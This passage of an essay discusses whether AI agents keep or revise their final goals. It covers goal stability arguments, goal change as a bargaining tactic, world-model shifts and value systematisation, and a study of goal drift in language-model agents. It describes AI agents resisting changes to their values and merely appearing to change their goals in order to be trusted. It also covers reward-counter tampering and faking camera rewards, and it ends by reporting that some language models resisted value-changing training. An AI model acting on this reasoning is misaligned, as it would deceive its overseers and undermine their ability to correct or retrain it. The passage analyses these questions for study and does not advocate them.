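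None of these experiments gave a generally intelligent system a small final goal and checked that the new goal had replaced the old one. Researchers could test this by retraining a general model to make paperclips, blocking its usual methods, and seeing whether it found others. They would then have to stop rewarding paperclips and see whether it kept making them. Even this might not be conclusive, because a sufficiently capable system could make paperclips throughout the test to protect its original goal.

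## Why an agent's goal may change as it learns, or stay fixed

Developers can change a system's goal by retraining it, but the goal might also change because of what the system learns or decides. Goal revision is a deliberate change, by developers or by the agent, while goal drift is a gradual change that nobody intended. Many writers on AI risk expect a capable agent to resist both. If they are right, a system that became generally intelligent while it had a large goal of its own would probably still have that goal today.

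### The case for a stable goal

Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon used an argument that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom had made earlier: an agent judges any new goal by its present one, so it will normally keep the goal it has. If the delivery robot expects to deliver 100 parcels a day with its present goal and 5 if it switches to caring about clean streets, it won't switch. In symbols, an agent whose goal is the utility function $U_1$ will switch to $U_2$ only if

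$$\mathbb{E}[U_1 \mid \text{switch to } U_2] > \mathbb{E}[U_1 \mid \text{keep } U_1]$$

How well the future would score on $U_2$ makes no difference.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls this the finality argument and gives a second version of it. In this version, only a higher goal could justify changing a goal, and by definition no goal ranks above a final one. He notes that the argument has inspired fear, because an AI with an absurd goal would pursue it forever, and hope, because an AI with the goal of serving humanity would never abandon it.

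The argument also applies to changes that an agent foresees in itself. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses Hortense, an imaginary woman invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will care, and cancel. To carry out her plan, she has to plot against her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she looks more like someone who changes her final goal twice a week than someone with one odd goal. An agent that could prevent such changes in itself would have good reason to do so.

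Some apparent changes of goal may not be real changes. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* considers an AI with an internal counter that measures progress towards its goal. The paper concludes that if the AI tampers with the counter instead of making progress, its final goal was a high number on the counter all along. This may be right, but it makes the stability argument harder to test, because we could reinterpret almost any change of final goal as our own mistake about the original goal.

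People seem to change what they live for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that evolution left human minds muddled, and that many people never had a well-defined final goal. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But some people starve themselves for a cause, so these drives don't always outweigh their other goals. Totschnig accepts that muddle explains some changes, but thinks others happen because people reach a new view of where value comes from.

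The stability argument describes what a rational agent would choose, so it applies only to an agent that can make that choice and enforce it. The agent must understand its goal well enough to compare possible futures, foresee a change to that goal, and be able to prevent it. An agent that has just started learning may be unable to do any of this. The delivery robot may have no goal to protect at first, and rewards change its parameters whether or not it has considered the change. By the time it understands how its training works, its goal may already have changed many times.

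The goal also has to concern the future. A robot that cares only about the parcel it is carrying has no reason to stop itself from caring about something else tomorrow.

The argument is therefore a reason to expect an agent's goal to stay fixed only once the agent is fairly capable. The goal it then protects may differ from the one it had while becoming capable.

### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

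Omohundro allowed for three exceptions in which an agent might change its utility function. The agent might care about the function's form, need to save the memory the function takes up, or get better treatment from other agents by changing it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* develops the third.

Suppose an AI that cares only about paperclips needs Alice's help. Her help would bring it 1,000 more paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would use up 200. Once Alice has helped, the AI would gain nothing by rewarding her. She foresees this and refuses. But if the AI visibly changed its goal so that breaking a promise was as bad as losing 500 paperclips, she could trust it. It would then end up with 800 more paperclips, so the change is worth making by the standard of the old goal.

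An AI can benefit from changing its goal to influence others only if it cares how they treat it and they can at least partly observe its goal. Even then, the change can backfire. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would visibly rather get nothing than less than $80 would probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would both get nothing.

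A goal of complete honesty could also put an AI at a disadvantage. For example, an AI might be defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knew the castle was strong would leave it alone, and one who knew it was weak would destroy it. An attacker who couldn't tell would only raid the fields. An AI that couldn't lie would announce that the castle was strong whenever it was, so its silence would reveal weakness, and it would lose the castle half the time. If everyone knew that the AI could lie, its announcements would carry no information and the attacker would always raid the fields. If losing the castle counts as a loss of 10 and a raid as a loss of 1, the honest AI loses 5 on average and the other loses 1.

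How much an AI would change its goal depends on its environment. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have no need to impress them and would keep its goal. An AI facing a few powerful agents would probably make some changes. The paper's most extreme case is a crowd of equally advanced AIs in which a slight disadvantage is fatal and nobody can agree to limit the competition. Each AI could gain an edge by giving a little more weight to influencing the others and a little less to its original goal. The survivors would eventually give almost no weight to their original goals.

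A series of sensible changes could also lead to an outcome that is terrible by the standard of the original goal. A paperclip maximiser might agree to value thumbtacks equally in order to win an ally. Later, a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips might threaten the maximiser and its ally with war. Because the maximiser now values both objects, it could be worth agreeing to hate paperclips if peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks. The paper suggests that the AI could guard against this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by the original standard.

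The best reply is that an AI would do even better if it only appeared to change its goal. Other agents would know this, so they might not trust even a genuine change. They might also worry that the AI had hidden a mechanism for switching back later. In repeated dealings, an AI could get some of the same benefits from a good reputation without changing its goal.

In these cases, the AI still follows the reasoning behind the stability argument, judging any change by its present goal, but in some environments it can conclude that it should change that goal. To do this, it must already be able to reason about promises, threats and its own goal, so these cases don't explain how the goal of an AI that has just started learning might change.

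### When the world model changes

Totschnig's more fundamental objection is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its world model, so learning about the world can change what the goal means to it.

Suppose the delivery robot's goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible north of the river. Its map shows one river with two banks, but it then discovers that the river splits around an island. The old goal gives a parcel a value of 1 on the north bank and 0 on the south bank, and the new map doesn't determine its value on the island. Of today's 100 parcels, 30 are for the north bank, 30 for the south bank and 40 for the island. Delivering them all would score 30 if the island doesn't count as north of the river and 70 if it does. Peter de Blanc described this kind of problem in 2011, in which a goal that refers to things in one world model may not be well defined in the model that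 replaces it.

Even paperclips raise such questions. Petersen asks whether an object still counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more of them. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a paperclip maximiser would be much less dangerous. Petersen thinks developers might avoid the question by specifying an exact alloy, shape and size. Totschnig doubts that this would work. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so even the metre depends on theories that might be wrong. If someone gave us an old goal involving phlogiston, a substance that chemists no longer believe in, we could conclude that it was impossible or try to work out what the people who set it would have wanted had they known what we know.

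*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses a good reply from Bostrom, which is that learning can change an agent's beliefs about its goal without changing the goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to follow the instructions in a sealed envelope. It might revise its guess about the instructions many times as it learns about the person who wrote them, but its goal would stay the same. Similarly, if the robot's goal is to deliver wherever its developers intended, it can learn whether that includes the island without changing its goal.

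This reply works only when something outside the agent settles the hard cases. If the robot simply values deliveries north of the river, there may be no further fact for it to discover about the island. It would then have to decide for itself, and its decision would partly determine its goal from then on. Totschnig adds that nobody can predict how a vastly more knowledgeable agent would interpret the words of its goal, so people would lose control of what it did even if the words never changed. Bostrom accepts that an AI might go through something like a scientific revolution in its values, and that keeping the result benign is an unsolved problem.

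How much would change is uncertain, as Totschnig admits. In the example, the discovery leaves the value of 60 of the 100 parcels untouched.

Totschnig's second argument is that learning could lead an agent to reject its goal altogether. A generally intelligent AI would understand that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it. It would therefore look for a value that supported making paperclips, and would drop the goal if it found none. He maintains that this holds on all four main views about where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

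This argument seems weaker than the first because it assumes that an AI must care whether its goal has such support. Dung's point about machines that write ethics papers without acting on them applies here too. The argument is least convincing if values come from the agent's own will, since an AI that wills making paperclips would then already have the support it needs.

### Beliefs and values that don't come apart

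A further challenge is Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, which *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* uses in its argument. Taylor denies that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve as it becomes more intelligent, and values, which stay the same. In her view, some of what we call values depend on the agent's concepts, language and ways of simplifying the world, so they change as its thinking improves. But she doesn't go as far as to predict, as that essay does, that agents will converge on one particular value.

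Beliefs and values can be hard to separate because different combinations of them can lead to the same choices. Suppose the robot thinks the bridge is open with probability 0.8 and values a delivery across it at 10. The expected value of trying is 8. It would also be 8 for a robot that thought the probability was 0.4 and valued the delivery at 20. If both robots valued a certain delivery on this side of the river at 7, both would try the bridge. More generally, if an agent's beliefs give more weight to some possible states of the world, and the values of outcomes in those states are reduced by the same factor, its choices will stay the same.

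Someone who believes in a clean division between beliefs and values could reply that experience separates the two robots. If the bridge is open on 80 days out of 100, the second robot will find that its predictions are wrong and correct them, leaving only the difference in values. This reply works when the agent can check its beliefs, but not for questions that no observation could settle. The planner with separate parts also shows that engineers can build the division in. It is an open question whether training produces anything like it in a single large network. The obliqueness thesis is most plausible for networks in which the same parameters store both knowledge and tendencies to act.

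### Goals too complex for a beginner

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent starts with a goal. Petersen argues that developers couldn't specify a complex one in advance. A program has to define each of its terms using simpler ones, down to basic operations such as addition, and philosophers can't even agree on how to define happiness in other words. Even "maximise paperclips" is hard to specify, because developers would have to decide whether staples, clamps or clips 20 nanometres long count. Since developers can't answer every such question beforehand, Petersen concludes that the AI must learn its final goal.

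But learning a final goal seems impossible, by an argument Petersen traces to Hume. To learn, an agent must correct itself by some standard. If it corrects its goal by a further standard, meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it has no further standard, any change to its goal is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning.

Petersen argues that an agent can make a vague goal more exact by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, goes from hoarding money to spreading cheer. We could say he learned a new final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and learned what it consisted of. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two descriptions.

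One proposed design makes this more precise. The agent considers several possible utility functions and gives each a probability of being the right one. It then scores a possible world $w$ by the average

$$\hat{U}(w) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid w)\,U_i(w)$$

Suppose the robot's goal is to serve the town's residents, and it thinks there is a 0.7 probability that they care only about speed and a 0.3 probability that they care only about quiet. A van scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, for a weighted average of 7. A bicycle scores 6 for speed and 10 for quiet, for an average of 7.2, so the robot takes the bicycle. If complaints about late parcels raise the first probability to 0.9, the van's average becomes 9 and the bicycle's 6.4. The robot then switches to the van, even though it still uses the same standard for weighing evidence about the residents.

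Petersen points out that an agent like this could cheat by favouring whichever version of its goal was easiest to satisfy, much as people sometimes decide they never wanted what they can't have. He is more optimistic about an AI that looks for the best overall fit. He thinks it might take into account its designers' goals, and eventually everyone's, which would come close to moral reasoning. But he puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically turn out moral at only about 30%, and he concedes that his argument wouldn't apply to an AI with a goal simple enough to need no learning.

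His argument about complex goals creates a problem for the size requirement. Suppose a learner could become generally intelligent only if it had a large final goal, such as improving people's lives. A beginner has no concept of a person, so it can't yet have that goal. A defender of the requirement could respond in several ways:

- The goal might grow with the agent. But then the agent began learning under a small goal, contrary to the assumption that its goal stayed the same.
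- The goal might refer to something the agent doesn't yet understand, like the letter in the envelope. It could then stay fixed, but the agent would have to learn what it meant, and until then it couldn't use that meaning to judge its own success.
- The large goal might be only the training objective. The training software would do the scoring, so the beginner would need no concepts. But this gives up premise 1, that a learner's final goal supplies its learning signal.
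- The goal might be to increase some signal that even a beginner can detect, such as a number on a reward counter. In a rich enough environment, almost anything could affect that number.

Only the last response leaves the original argument intact. Its drawback is that the agent then cares about the number and not about whatever the number was supposed to measure. Petersen's example is a paperclip maker that earns reward when its cameras show a large pile of paperclips, and learns to look at photographs of paperclips instead. He suggests using several rewards at once, such as the sight of the pile, the feel of wire going in and the sound of clips landing on each other. Faking all of these would be harder than faking one, and together they might lead the agent to value paperclips themselves. If this worked, the agent would acquire a complex goal from several simple ones as it learned.

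The requirement therefore still holds, despite this problem, for goals that are large because of the environment. It fails for goals that are large because they contain many concepts, unless the agent can start with less than the full goal.

### Where a changing goal might lead

If goals change as agents learn, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that they will move towards intelligence itself and towards keeping options open. It argues that a paperclip maximiser's goal would put it at a disadvantage, since it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of each new theory of physics and defend itself against rivals that pursued power more directly. The essay also cites human history, in which an urge to explore the next valley grew into a desire to map the universe.

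Small differences in growth could matter a great deal in a long competition. If two agents start with equal resources, and one's grow by 10% a year while the other's grow by 9% because it uses some to make paperclips, the first will have about 2.5 times as much after a century and more than 9,000 times as much after a thousand years. However, a patient paperclip maximiser would reinvest everything until it had won, and only then make paperclips. It would grow just as fast, except for the resources it used to remember what it was growing for. The essay acknowledges this reply but expresses doubt that such an agent's motives would remain stable as it learned.

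Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that ants are hugely successful without being very intelligent, so vast numbers of simple, quickly changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author also takes seriously the possibility that an AI with a trivial goal could defeat all its rivals before selection had time to act, though such an AI would still need a lot of intelligence to stay in control. The author would count it as evidence against the prediction if increasingly capable models kept their exact training goals through major changes in their world models.

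Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* predicts that agents will systematise their values, coming to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. An AI that valued curiosity and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world in general, while one that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would ideally have wanted.

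Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which is the tendency to preserve existing values. Suppose an agent has ten values that each take 50 bits to store, for a total of 500 bits. If a single 100-bit principle covers eight of them, the agent can store the principle and the other two values in 200 bits. Dropping those two values would save another 100 bits, but a conservative agent would keep them.

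Values can also become narrower. If an AI that values acquiring resources is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource, valuing money will earn just as much reward as valuing resources in general. The broader value might then disappear, especially if the narrower one is simpler to represent. Whether an agent's values broaden or narrow therefore depends on its later training as well as its intelligence.

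The most extreme prediction is that values keep getting simpler until they become absurd. Intelligence involves finding short descriptions of complicated things, so a very intelligent agent might compress its values too. Some of the simplest possible values assign the same small score to every copy of some tiny pattern and add up the scores. An agent with such a value would try to fill the universe with copies of the pattern. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt this prediction. First, an agent even roughly as conservative as people would resist such a drastic change. Second, a tiny pattern might not be the simplest thing for the agent to value, because even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales. If it already used a concept of intelligence or human flourishing to make predictions, valuing that would take little extra description.

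None of these predictions has strong evidence behind it. But under the first two, a system could have a broad goal because it became intelligent, which the size requirement doesn't account for. Finding that a generally intelligent system has a broad goal now wouldn't show that it had one while it was learning.

### Drift in language-model agents

In a 2025 report on goal drift, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether language-model agents keep to their goals during long tasks. They gave each agent a goal in its initial instructions, then put it in situations that favoured competing goals. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns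 in the preceding text as it got longer.

These were early agents, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable current ones are. The results also concern an instructed task rather than a final goal. The agents' parameters did not change during the experiments, so a fresh copy given the same instruction would have started without any drift. An agent could drift because it had lost track of an early instruction among thousands of later words, even if its final goal had not changed. Heylighen argues that language models have no goals beyond those they get from users' prompts. If so, these agents had no final goal that could have drifted.

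According to the stability argument, however, an agent that understands its situation will try to prevent changes to its values. Some language models have done this when they believed that training would change theirs.
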